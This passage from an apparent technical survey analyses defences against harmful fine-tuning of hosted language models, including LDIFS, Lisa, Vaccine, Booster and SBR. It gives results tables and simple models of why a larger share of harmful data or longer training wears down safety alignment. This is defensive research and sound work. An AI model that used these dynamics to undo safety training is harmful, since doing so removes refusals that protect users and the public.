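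Because the inputs come from the upload, the protection also depends on what the upload contains. If few examples are harmful, the penalty mostly compares activations on harmless text, and safety on harmful requests relies on the kind of carry-over that Mukhoti and colleagues found in images. If many are harmful, the task loss on harmful answers carries more weight, but so does the penalty on those same examples, so in principle a rising harmful ratio doesn't overwhelm the penalty. The result still depends on whether λ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the task loss on each harmful example.

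LDIFS can also preserve the reference model's biases and other undesirable behaviour, as Mukhoti and colleagues warned. This matters because much of this research uses weakly aligned models. In the *Lisa* experiments, the aligned model had a harmful score of 33.9 before any user training, and a penalty for moving away from that model does not encourage a lower score.

The penalty also cannot distinguish harmful changes from the changes the user wants. In the *Antidote* experiments by Huang and colleagues, with a fifth of the data harmful, Llama-2-7B with LDIFS solved only 6.1% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, against 21.9% with no defence. Its harmful score was 68.5, against 77.8 with no defence. On SST-2, the film-review task, LDIFS lowered accuracy by just two points.

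LDIFS had the opposite effect on mathematics in a newer model. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already safety-trained, on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K. Accuracy was 73.8% with LDIFS and 68.4% with no defence. This is probably because the model was already good at mathematics, so keeping it close to its starting state helped. Llama-2-7B had to change a lot to learn the task, and LDIFS prevented that.

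Ham and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty:

| LDIFS penalty strength λ | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| 0.001 | 18.3 | 74.3 |
| 0.01 | 17.2 | 73.8 |
| 0.1 | 29.7 | 73.9 |
| 1 | 74.6 | 69.1 |
| 10 | 71.0 | 69.4 |

According to the loss formula, a stronger penalty should hold the model closer to its aligned starting point and make it safer, yet at λ = 1 the protection disappeared. The optimiser may have failed to minimise a loss dominated by the penalty. A provider therefore can't assume that a larger λ is safer. The best value also varies between set-ups. Huang and colleagues chose 0.0001 for *Antidote*, a hundredth of the value Ham and colleagues used.

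### Lisa's starting point: alternating between two datasets

Lisa grew out of a simpler idea, which is to keep training on safe answers while the model learns the customer's task. Huang and colleagues wanted weights w that minimise

f(w) + h(w)

where f is the loss on the alignment data, as before, and h is now the loss on everything the customer uploaded, harmful examples included. They took K₁ training steps on alignment data, then K₂ steps on the customer's data, and repeated the cycle. They call this bi-state optimisation.

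The scheme helps little unless alignment gets a large share of the steps. With a tenth of the customer's data harmful and 1,000 steps per cycle split between alignment and the customer's data, the harmful score was 46.0 with 500 alignment steps, 48.4 with 100, and 51.6 with none, the same as for ordinary fine-tuning. The 100-step split is more practical than the even one because alignment takes computing time that the provider would rather spend on the customer's task, but it lowered the score by only about three points.

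Huang and colleagues blame excess drift, their term for the weights moving too far during each phase towards a point that suits only one of the two datasets. A toy model with a single weight shows how this can happen. The alignment loss is f(w) = ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the customer's loss is h(w) = ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Their sum is lowest at w = 0.5. But if each phase runs until its own loss stops falling, the weight goes to 0, then to 1, then back to 0. Each cycle ends with the customer's phase, so the finished model has w = 1, the same result as training without any alignment phases.

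### The proximal term

Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", makes each phase reluctant to move far from where the previous one ended. It does this with a proximal term, a penalty on the squared distance between the current weights and a reference set of weights. The two phases become

Alignment phase: w̃ₜ₊₁ = the w that minimises f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

Customer phase: wₜ₊₁ = the w that minimises h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

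Here wₜ stands for the weights at the end of the previous customer phase, and w̃ₜ₊₁ for the weights at the end of the new alignment phase. The number ρ sets the strength of the proximal term and is unrelated to the ρ in Vaccine.

In practice, Lisa takes a fixed number of steps in each phase and doesn't wait for the exact minimum. With the default settings of 100 alignment steps, 900 customer steps and ρ = 1, one cycle runs as follows:

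1. Save the current weights wₜ as the reference.
2. Take 100 steps on batches of harmful requests with safe answers. At each step, add ρ(w − wₜ) to the gradient, which pulls the weights back towards the reference.
3. Save the resulting weights w̃ₜ₊₁ as the new reference.
4. Take 900 steps on batches of the customer's data, this time adding ρ(w − w̃ₜ₊₁) to the gradient.
5. Start the next cycle from the weights this produces.

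In the toy model with ρ = 2, the weight starts at 0, the aligned value, so the first alignment phase leaves it there. The customer phase moves it to 0.33, where the pulls of the customer's data and the reference balance. The next alignment phase brings it back to 0.22, and the next customer phase takes it to 0.48. Eventually the weight alternates between 0.4 after each alignment phase and 0.6 after each customer phase. The finished model has w = 0.6, which is much closer to the halfway point than the w = 1 that plain alternation produced.

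### What the convergence theorem covers

Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Lisa settles down. As the cycles continue, the gradient of the alignment loss at w̃ and the gradient of the customer's loss at w cancel out:

∇f(w̃) + ∇h(w) → 0

The proof relies on these assumptions:

- Neither loss can fall without limit, and both are smooth. Smoothness means that when the weights move a certain distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance, for some constant L.
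- The proximal strength ρ is greater than L.
- The combined objective satisfies the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, a condition on how flat it can become near the limit. It determines whether Lisa gets there in a finite number of cycles, at a steady geometric rate or more slowly.
- At least some subsequence of the weights approaches a limit.
- Each phase finds the exact minimum of its own objective.

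Real training doesn't satisfy the last assumption, because each phase is a few hundred steps on small random batches. The theorem also gives no way to find L for a language model, so a provider can't use it to choose ρ.

The theorem shows that the two gradients cancel when they are taken at two different sets of weights, w̃ and w. The Lisa paper describes the limit as a stationary point of f + h, where the gradient of the combined loss is zero, but that would require the gradients to cancel at the same weights. In the toy model, the gradients are 0.4 at w̃ = 0.4 and −0.4 at w = 0.6, so they cancel, but the finished model is at 0.6 and the combined loss is lowest at 0.5. A larger ρ narrows this gap, and with ρ = 10 the weight ends at about 0.52.

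The bigger limitation for safety is that the objective includes the customer's loss h, which covers the harmful examples, so even perfect convergence would produce a compromise between refusing harmful requests and complying with them. The theorem supports using a proximal term to stabilise training but does not bound the harmful score.

### Which part of Lisa does the work

Huang and colleagues tested the two components separately on SST-2. With 30% of the customer's data harmful, the results were:

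| Training on the customer's data | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.6 | 95.3 |
| Alternation alone | 50.6 | 95.2 |
| Proximal term alone | 34.1 | 85.0 |
| Both (Lisa) | 43.6 | 94.0 |

Most of Lisa's safety comes from its proximal term. On its own, the term kept the harmful score close to the aligned model's 33.9, but it lowered accuracy on an easy task by ten points because it held the weights near a starting point that couldn't yet do the task. Adding the alignment phases, which rehearse safe answers, recovered nine of those points but lost about half of the safety gain. Rehearsal therefore seems to matter mainly because it lets the weights move further without losing all of their safety training.

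Another baseline in the same paper complicates this reading. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), as Huang and colleagues describe it, penalises the squared distance from the aligned weights throughout the run. This seems almost the same as using the proximal term alone, yet at the same harmful ratio EWC had a harmful score of 46.5 and an accuracy of only 11.8%. The two penalties may have differed in strength, or the reference in the proximal-only version may have moved between cycles. Either way, EWC's poor result is weak evidence about fixed references in general.

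The proximal term also makes the split of steps between the phases matter less. The next table compares alternation alone with Lisa as the customer's share of the steps rises, when a tenth of the data is harmful. It gives Lisa's accuracy on both SST-2 and GSM8K, but harmful scores only for SST-2.

| Alignment / customer steps | Harmful score, alternation alone | Harmful score, Lisa | SST-2 accuracy, Lisa | GSM8K accuracy, Lisa |
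|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 94.6 | 18.7 |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 94.4 | 17.3 |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 95.1 | 14.3 |
| 0 / 1,000 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 86.0 | 4.2 |

Lisa was safer with 100 alignment steps per cycle than alternation alone was with 500. In the bottom row, where alignment gets no steps, only Lisa's proximal term remains, and it again improves safety but lowers accuracy.

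Huang and colleagues report that more customer steps raise accuracy until alignment gets almost none, but on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark accuracy fell from 18.7% to 14.3% as the customer's share rose from 100 steps to 900. This may be because each phase can move the weights only so far from its reference, so the proximal term resists many of the steps in a long customer phase. Changing the reference more often would then let the model learn more. If so, the default split of 100 alignment steps and 900 customer steps is a poor choice for demanding tasks.

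### Choosing the proximal strength

On SST-2, a stronger proximal term made the model steadily safer at little cost:

| Proximal strength ρ | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 95.4 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 95.9 |
| 0.1 | 47.4 | 96.3 |
| 0.5 | 41.7 | 95.9 |
| 1 | 40.9 | 95.1 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 94.6 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 94.5 |

Setting ρ to 0.01 was no better than using no proximal term. Raising ρ from 0 to 10 lowered the harmful score by 12.7 points and accuracy by less than one point. SST-2 is easy to learn, though, and accuracy would probably fall more on a harder task.

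Ham and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GSM8K, again with a tenth of the data harmful. At ρ = 0.01, Lisa's harmful score was 73.6, only slightly below the 75.2 measured without a defence. It fell to 55.8 at ρ = 1 and to 26.8 at ρ = 10, while accuracy rose slightly, from 66.9% to 69.1%. Raising ρ to 20 did not reduce the harmful score further (28.9).

Researchers who use Lisa as a baseline have set ρ to very different values. Ham and colleagues used 10. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and used 0.1. When Huang and colleagues compared Lisa with Booster, they searched from 0.001 to 1 and chose 0.01. That may have suited their set-up, since the right value depends on the model, the learning rate and the adapter. But in both of the sweeps above, Lisa's constraint had little effect at ρ = 0.01. The 2026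 paper's search and Huang and colleagues' search also stopped at 1, so neither could have found the value that worked best for Ham and colleagues. ρ is therefore the first thing to check when Lisa does badly in a comparison.

### A fixed reference and a moving one

LDIFS measures every change from the same aligned model throughout the run, while Lisa's reference changes twice in each cycle. Lisa's proximal term therefore limits how far the weights move within one phase, but not over the whole run, which lasts about 20 cycles in the *Lisa* experiments. If each customer phase moves the weights a little further than the following alignment phase brings them back, they can end up far from where they started. Lisa relies on repeated training on safe answers to prevent this.

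That practice requires alignment data for every job. Huang and colleagues reused the BeaverTails answers from the original safety training, which is easy for a company that aligned the model itself. Amazon would have to supply its own alignment data when fine-tuning a Llama model that Meta aligned. LDIFS needs no safety data during user training, only the original weights to compare against. But the alignment data lets Lisa train directly on harmful requests with safe answers, even when the customer's upload contains no harmful requests.

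Each cycle of Lisa includes the same amount of safety training, whatever the customer uploads. At the default settings, with batches of five, a cycle uses 500 safe answers and 4,500 of the customer's examples. If a tenth of the upload is harmful, the model trains on about 450 harmful answers per cycle, roughly one for each safe answer. If half is harmful, it trains on about 2,250, more than four for each safe answer, and the proximal term has to counteract the additional harmful training.

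## Why more harmful data can undo a hardened model: theory and measurements inside the model

Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster harden the model before the customer's data arrives. During the customer's training run, each harmful example pushes the weights towards compliance, and nothing in the training procedure pushes them back. LDIFS and Lisa add a constraint that opposes this push at every step. In theory, hardening should therefore delay the damage, while a training constraint should limit it. Measurements inside models support the claim about hardening fairly well. A constraint seems to limit the damage only if it acts on the right quantity, and distance from the original weights appears to be the wrong one.

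### A one-variable illustration

A hypothetical model with a single weight w can illustrate the argument. The model is safe at w = 0 and harmful at w = 1, values chosen for convenience.

Harmful examples have the loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. If a fraction p of the examples are harmful and the others don't affect w, an average training step with learning rate η moves the weight by ηp(1 − w). Each step covers the same fraction, ηp, of the remaining distance to 1. Starting from 0, the weight after t steps is

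w = 1 − (1 − ηp)ᵗ

With η = 0.01 and p = 0.1, w reaches 0.63 after 1,000 steps. If hardening cuts the harmful gradient to a quarter of its size, w reaches only 0.22 in the same run. Raising p to 0.4 quadruples the harmful gradient and brings w back to 0.63. Quadrupling the learning rate or the number of steps instead has the same effect on w.

Now suppose the provider doesn't harden the model but rehearses safe answers throughout the run, with weight a. This adds a pull of aw towards zero. The two pulls balance when p(1 − w) = aw, so the weight settles at

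w = p/(p + a)

With a = 0.4, this value is 0.20 at p = 0.1, 0.50 at p = 0.4 and 0.71 at p = 1, however long the run lasts.

| Harmful ratio and length of run | No defence | Hardening | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, 1,000 steps | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| p = 0.1, 10,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| p = 0.4, 100 steps | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| p = 0.4, 1,000 steps | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| p = 1, 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

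Hardening delays the damage and rehearsal limits it, but both do worse as p rises. Neither is always better. After 100 steps at p = 0.4, the hardened model is much safer, because rehearsal does little until the weight has moved some distance from zero. The comparison also depends on the strength chosen for each defence. With a = 0.1, rehearsal would let w settle at 0.50 even when only a tenth of the data is harmful.

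Penalising distance from a fixed safe reference, as LDIFS does, works like rehearsal here because it also pulls w towards zero. Lisa's proximal term has a moving reference, so on its own it would only delay the damage. Lisa's phases of safety training have to limit how large the damage gets.

The illustration leaves out a lot:

- A real model has billions of weights, so there are many routes to harmful behaviour and distance from the safe model need not measure harm.
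- Harmless examples also move the weights.
- Hardening probably doesn't reduce the gradient by a constant factor. If it works best near the released weights, its effect fades as training goes on.
- Most of these experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If all the data were harmful, AdamW would largely cancel a uniform cut in the gradient. In mixed data, the cut still makes harmful examples count for less than harmless ones. In principle, this is another reason for hardening to weaken as p rises.

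### Weak and strong resistance

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, similarly distinguishes strong from weak resistance. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness, such as a classifier's score, and the highest acceptable value, φ. Resistance is strong if the model's harmfulness never exceeds φ, however many steps of harmful training it undergoes, and weak if it exceeds φ only after many steps, ideally more than the attacker's budget allows.

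If the threshold φ is 0.5 in the illustration, then at p = 0.1 the undefended model passes it after 693 steps and the hardened model after about 2,770, which is weak resistance. Rehearsal with a = 0.4 keeps w from exceeding 0.5 indefinitely for any p up to 0.4, which is strong resistance. But at p = 1, the undefended model passes the threshold after 69 steps, the rehearsed model after 86, and the hardened model after 277. So a constraint that is too weak for the harmful ratio may delay the crossing less than hardening does.

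These definitions assume that the attacker trains only on harmful examples, so they don't include the harmful ratio. In a hosted service, the ratio helps determine the amount of harmful training. With 1,000 examples and 20 epochs, a model trains on harmful examples 2,000 times at p = 0.1 and 4,000 times at p = 0.2. Even if the provider fixes the number of epochs and the learning rate, the customer can increase the amount of harmful training by uploading a larger share of harmful examples.

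*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* offers two choices of φ. The stricter one requires the model to be no more harmful after the attack than the safety-trained model was before it. The looser one only requires the model to be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues don't regard as a real defence. Many published results meet only the looser standard, including the small improvement from LDIFS when Llama-2-7B was trained on mathematics data.

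The framework's other conditions match the aims of RepNoise. A defended model should keep its general abilities, resist unseen harmful examples and, ideally, still learn harmless tasks. A defence can fail on unseen examples even without a long training run, as RepNoise did with HEX-PHI.

### Why the delay runs out

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on how fast harmful training can proceed. It starts from an earlier proposal to slow this training by changing the curvature of the harmful loss. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes in a given direction, and the condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. A loss with a high κ resembles a long, narrow valley. Gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid bouncing between the steep sides, so it moves slowly along the floor.

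The earlier argument relied on an upper bound, which says how much harmful loss could remain after t steps. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that a slowly falling upper bound doesn't prove slow progress, because the true loss might be far below it. They therefore derived lower bounds as well. Write G₀ for the gap between the harmful loss at release and its minimum, and Gₜ for the gap after t steps. For κ above 2 and all but very small learning rates, their bound has the form

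Gₜ ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ G₀ − R

R grows with the learning rate and with the squared lengths of the gradients during training. To guarantee slow progress, a defender needs small harmful gradients as well as a high condition number κ, because large gradients can make R so big that the bound guarantees nothing.

The guarantee also weakens with every step, because its first term approaches zero for any finite κ. For κ = 1,000, that term is 74% of the original gap after 100 steps and 5% after 1,000, before subtracting R.

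The bounds assume a bowl-shaped loss and training on the whole dataset at each step, and neither holds when someone fine-tunes a language model. They also treat a single loss, so they don't include p, the fraction of the data that is harmful. In a mixed dataset, the harmful part of the average gradient is multiplied by p, which is roughly like training on the harmful loss with learning rate ηp. A higher fraction of harmful data should therefore end the delay sooner.

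One experiment gives some support to the idea that gradient size and curvature both matter. Nguyen and colleagues built a defence called BECON, which combines a flattening penalty much like Booster's with two curvature terms that raise the condition number. When they trained Llama-2-7B on a mix of one-fifth harmful data and four-fifths GSM8K mathematics data, the harmful score was 23.9 with neither part, 20.1 with the curvature terms alone, 10.4 with the flattening penalty alone and 3.7 with both. They still concluded that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

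Other researchers doubt that flattening can work against a determined attacker. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, also treat resistance to harmful training as a matter of slowing it down. They considered several ways to do this:

- A defender could trap the model at a point where the harmful loss is high but every small step makes it higher. Such points are rare in large networks and hard to find, and some training methods can escape them.
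- A defender could move the released weights further from harmful ones. But fine-tuning usually needs only a small change, and earlier attempts to increase the distance didn't work.
- A defender could raise the curvature, which forces the attacker to use a lower learning rate. They chose this option for their own method.

They expect simple flattening to fail because a flatter loss tolerates a higher learning rate. This objection applies fully to open-weight models, whose users choose the learning rate. It matters less in a hosted service where the provider sets the rate, although Google lets its customers apply a multiplier to it.

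Rosati and colleagues also proved that someone who has the weights and knows enough about the defence can undo a broad class of these methods, including their own. They argue that stopping skilled attackers will require something other than slower training. But they think slower training is still useful against accidental misuse, which may be the more common problem in fine-tuning services.

### Four loss templates

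*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) made the argument more concrete by examining what 15 defences optimise before release. It sorted their objectives into four templates. Below, θ stands for the weights, L_align is the loss on the behaviour the developer wants to keep, L_h is the loss on harmful answers, and L_c is the loss on tasks that measure general ability.

| Template | Objective | Where the protection may end | Examples |
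|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | When training changes the model by more than the disturbances in Δ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine |
| Information removal | L_align − βL_h + αR_purge | When training rebuilds useful activations on harmful text | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L_align + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack | When the real attack goes beyond the simulated one | Booster, TAR |
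| Coupling trap | L_align + L_couple | When training breaks the link between learning harm and losing general ability | SEAM, SDD |

R_purge is a penalty that removes information from activations on harmful text, as RepNoise's noise term is meant to do. R penalises some property of the model after the simulated attack, which in Booster is how far the harmful loss has dropped. L_couple ties progress on harmful data to worse performance on ordinary tasks, so that an attacker ends up with a harmful but useless model. SEAM does this by training the harmful and harmless gradients to point in opposite directions. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text.

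In every template, the developer prepares for a limited attack, and nothing enforces the protection after release. The developer also commits first, so the attacker can see the weights before choosing how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues, who worked with open-weight models, predicted that continued training would erode resistance, and in all 72 of their runs with defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release. In a hosted service, the provider chooses the length of the run but the customer chooses the data, so a higher proportion of harmful data can have a similar effect to longer training.

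The templates simplify the methods. Zloczower and colleagues state that every defence they surveyed includes a term for general ability, but the published objectives of Vaccine and Booster contain no separate term for it. The argument explains why protection can end but doesn't predict when. It is least developed for RepNoise, whose objective specifies no size or length of attack, and Zloczower and colleagues didn't test any method from RepNoise's template.

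### Measurements of drift and loss

If the delay argument is right, harmful training should change a hardened model in the same direction as an undefended one, but more slowly. The developers of these methods recorded several quantities relevant to this prediction.

*Vaccine* found that embedding drift and alignment loss both rose with the share of harmful data. *Lisa* also found that alignment loss rose.

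In the *Vaccine* experiments, the timing also fits the idea that drift causes the model to forget its safety training. In a run of about 4,000 steps with 10% harmful data, drift in the ordinarily aligned model began to climb at around step 1,000, while the alignment loss began to rise only after about step 1,500. Vaccine reduced both. But drift coming first doesn't prove that it causes the forgetting, since changes in the weights could produce both effects.

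Huang and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions at several ratios of harmful data. At high ratios, the activations of both the ordinary model and the Vaccine model drifted in a particular direction, but the Vaccine model's drifted less.

Their results for different disturbance sizes ρ raise a problem for this explanation. The table shows the alignment loss at the first and last steps of the customer's training when a tenth of the data is harmful.

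| Vaccine's disturbance size ρ | Alignment loss, first step | Alignment loss, last step | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0040 | 0.0437 | 54.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0041 | 0.0300 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 0.0047 | 0.0075 | 54.4 |
| 2 | 0.0051 | 0.0065 | 49.0 |
| 5 | 0.0059 | 0.0071 | 46.2 |
| 10 | 0.0077 | 0.0089 | 44.2 |

Raising Vaccine's ρ from 0.01 to 1 cut the final alignment loss by 83% but did not change the harmful score. Raising it from 2 to 10 increased the final loss slightly but lowered the harmful score. Vaccine evidently helps a model retain the safe answers it trained on, but that retention is a poor guide to how the model handles new harmful requests. The model had trained on the alignment examples 50 times, so it may have largely memorised them.

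Huang and colleagues, who developed Booster, measured the harmful loss directly in an ordinarily aligned model. Training on harmful examples sharply reduced this loss, while training on SST-2 film reviews raised it slightly. The illustration's assumption that harmless examples don't affect safety is therefore close to the truth, at least for this easy task.

They then compared ordinary alignment with Booster over 2,000 steps on data that was 10% harmful. The ordinary model's harmful loss started high and fell steeply. Booster's started lower but fell slowly, and ended clearly higher. Booster's harmful score rose little, while the ordinary model's was still climbing after 2,000 steps. These results are consistent with Booster flattening the harmful loss near the released weights. The run was too short to show whether Booster's harmful loss would eventually fall as far as the ordinary model's.

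Vaccine and RepNoise slowed the damage less in a similar test. For *Panacea*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models, one prepared with ordinary alignment, one with Vaccine and one with RepNoise, again with a tenth of the data harmful. The harmful losses started at different levels, but all fell during training. All three harmful scores rose, though more slowly for the two hardened models. The learning rate was twice that of the *Booster* experiments, so a hardened model would lose its protection in fewer steps. They took the result as a reason to repair models after fine-tuning instead of hardening them in advance.

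These curves are the best direct evidence for the delay argument, but neither the *Booster* nor the *Panacea* experiments tracked a hardened model's harmful loss at several ratios of harmful data. It is therefore still an inference that the same slow decline speeds up when more of the data is harmful.

### How well rehearsal limits the damage

For *Lisa*, Huang and colleagues tracked a model trained alternately on safe answers and the customer's data, without the proximal term. The alignment loss rose sharply when safe answers got only a small share of the steps, and rose least when each cycle had 900 alignment steps and 100 customer steps. This split was also the only one where the gradient of the combined loss kept falling to near zero, and it had the smallest distance between the weights at the end of one phase and the end of the next. With less safety training, the weights kept shifting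 back and forth between the two datasets instead of converging on values that fit both.

We can roughly check the illustration against their harmful scores. If 100 of every 1,000 steps use safe answers and a tenth of the data in the other 900 is harmful, the pull towards safety has weight 0.1 and the pull towards harm has weight 0.09, so w should settle at 0.09/0.19, or 0.47. To compare, we can rescale the observed scores so that 0 is the score with only alignment steps (34.0) and 1 is the score with none (51.6).

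| Alignment / customer steps | Predicted w | Observed position |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 100 / 900 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

Rehearsal in long alternating phases limited the damage much less than a simple balance of forces predicts, partly because each cycle ends with the customer's data. Mixing safe answers into every batch might come closer to the prediction. Lisa's proximal term is meant to reduce the swings between phases, and it did lower the harmful scores in these experiments, but it assumes that keeping the weights close together keeps the model safe.

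### Harmful models that stay close to the safe one

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tested that idea by training Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples while penalising distance from the safe weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88.

A similar test, with a penalty on changes in the activations at all layers, had the same outcome. Between steps 120 and 480, the average embedding drift stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59.

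In both tests, ordinary training on film reviews without any penalty changed the model more than the harmful training did. For instance, the weights moved by more than 2, over twice as far as in the harmful run. So a provider can't recognise a harmful run by how much the model has changed. A limit strict enough to block harmful training might also allow too little change for the customer's legitimate task, though harmless training might still work with a smaller change under the penalty.

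Lu and colleagues explain these results by parameter redundancy. A large model has far more weights than it needs for any one behaviour, so many settings produce the same behaviour. A penalty on distance limits how far the weights move but not in which direction. For example, suppose a model has two weights and only the first affects safety. The points (0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0) are both 0.9 away from the safe model at (0, 0), but only (0.9, 0) is harmful. Training can move from the harmless point to the harmful one without increasing the penalty. A model with billions of weights has far more such paths.

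A further experiment confined training to eight randomly chosen sets of directions in weight space, one set at a time. The model became harmful in all eight cases, with harmful scores above 65, although the weight changes had almost nothing in common. So blocking a few known harmful directions is unlikely to protect the model.

These findings weaken the case for simple distance penalties, but they don't show that every constraint fails. The weight-distance test used one penalty strength and only harmful data. It also left out Lisa's rehearsal of safe answers, the part that should limit the damage if the earlier reasoning is right. In Ham and colleagues' experiments, both Lisa and LDIFS made the model much safer at well-chosen strengths. So a distance penalty can help, but a provider can't judge from the distance alone whether the model is still safe.

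The results are also less directly relevant to hardening than Lu and colleagues suggest. Vaccine trains a model to tolerate drift and doesn't restrict it during the customer's run, though they describe it as restricting drift. Their evidence does weaken Vaccine's premise that the size of the drift determines the damage. They also describe Booster as blocking particular harmful directions, but its penalty is roughly proportional to the length of the whole harmful gradient. Because no direction can be steeper than the gradient, the harmful loss is flat in every direction at the released weights when the penalty works.

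### Anchoring the final hidden state

Lu and colleagues concluded that a defence should act where the model has no alternative route. Their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), constrains the last set of activations before the model chooses a word, called the final hidden state. The model computes a score for each possible next word t as

score(t) = h · uₜ

where h is the final hidden state and uₜ is a fixed list of numbers for that word. The model then turns the scores into probabilities. If the first word of a refusal scores 5 and the first word of a compliant answer scores 2, the refusal is e³, or about 20, times as likely. Since the uₜ don't change, training can make the compliant word more likely only by changing h.

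SBR is a fine-tuning-stage defence and works as follows:

1. Before the customer's run, the provider feeds a few harmful questions, called anchors, into the aligned model and saves the final hidden state at the end of each question.
2. At each training step, the provider feeds the same questions into the current model.
3. The provider adds the average squared distance between the new and saved hidden states, multiplied by a strength λ, to the loss on the customer's data.

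The loss has much the same form as that of LDIFS:

L(w) = L_task(w) + λ · (1/K) Σ ‖h(xᵢ; w) − h(xᵢ; w₀)‖²

Here K is the number of anchors, xᵢ is an anchor question and w₀ is the aligned model. LDIFS and SBR differ mainly in the inputs on which they compare activations. LDIFS uses the customer's own examples, which may include few harmful requests. SBR always uses harmful questions chosen by the provider, and compares activations at the point where the model would begin to refuse. SBR therefore constrains refusal directly, and the strength of the constraint doesn't depend on what the customer uploads.

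When a tenth of the data was harmful, SBR lowered the harmful score on SST-2 from 67.8 to 5.8, while accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 94.2%. Lu and colleagues then applied the same constraint to other layers of the 32-layer model. At layer 2, the harmful score was 76.8, worse than with no defence. The score fell gradually as the constraint moved to later layers, but was still 55.9 at layer 30. Only the final layer gave good protection. Lu and colleagues argue that the layers after a constrained one can rebuild the harmful answer, and the final layer has none after it. This experiment tests the redundancy account more directly than the distance measurements do, because only the position of the constraint changes.

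In the original LDIFS experiments on images, by contrast, constraining only the last layer preserved much less of the model's earlier ability. But LDIFS was meant to preserve a wide range of abilities, whereas SBR needs to preserve a single behaviour.

A single anchor question was enough to reduce the harmful score to about 6. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the way aligned models represent harmful requests. They found that, in the final hidden state, the average squared distance from the anchor "How to make a homemade bomb?" was about 2.5 for harmful questions the method had not used and about 6.8 for harmless inputs, which were film reviews. Holding the hidden state of one harmful question in place may therefore hold those of others too, while leaving those of harmless inputs free to change. But film reviews look nothing like questions. A harmless question that sounds dangerous, such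 as how to kill a computer process, might be much closer to the anchor, and these measurements don't show whether SBR would make the model refuse it.

SBR keeps the model's responses close to those it gave before the run, so it can only preserve refusals that the safety training already produced. It also constrains the hidden state only at the end of each question, where the answer begins. If a few harmless opening words satisfied the constraint, the rest of the answer could still be harmful. This probably happened rarely in these experiments, since the harmful scores were low, but the attackers had not adapted their data to the defence.

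## Harmful-ratio experiments by the defences' developers

If hardening only delays the damage, a hardened model should lose its advantage over an undefended one as the harmful ratio rises, while a constraint on the user's training should keep part of its advantage. The four papers from 2024 and 2025 that introduced Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and Antidote provide data to check this. Tiansheng Huang and Ling Liu co-wrote all four. In each paper, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on SST-2 film reviews for 20 epochs, raised the share of harmful BeaverTails examples in the data and measured the harmful score.

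The results differ between experiments. Vaccine helps in one but has no effect in another, and Lisa's harmful score at p = 0.1 ranges from 23.7 to 64.8. The undefended model's score varies just as much, so each defence needs to be compared with the undefended model in the same table.

### Vaccine's shrinking lead

For *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a LoRA adapter of rank 8. They compared Vaccine with two methods that act during the customer's run: the weight-distance penalty EWC, and VLGuard, which mixes safe answers into the customer's data. The harmful scores were:

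| Harmful ratio | No defence | Vaccine | VLGuard | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| 0.05 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 54.0 | 50.6 |
| 0.1 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 50.6 |
| 0.2 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 50.6 |

On clean data (p = 0), Vaccine's score was 6.2 points lower than the undefended model's. It hardly changed up to p = 0.05, where Vaccine's advantage was 9.8 points. The advantage then shrank to 7.0 points at p = 0.1 and 3.4 at p = 0.2. Between p = 0 and p = 0.2, Vaccine's score rose by 14.2 points, compared with 11.4 for the undefended model.

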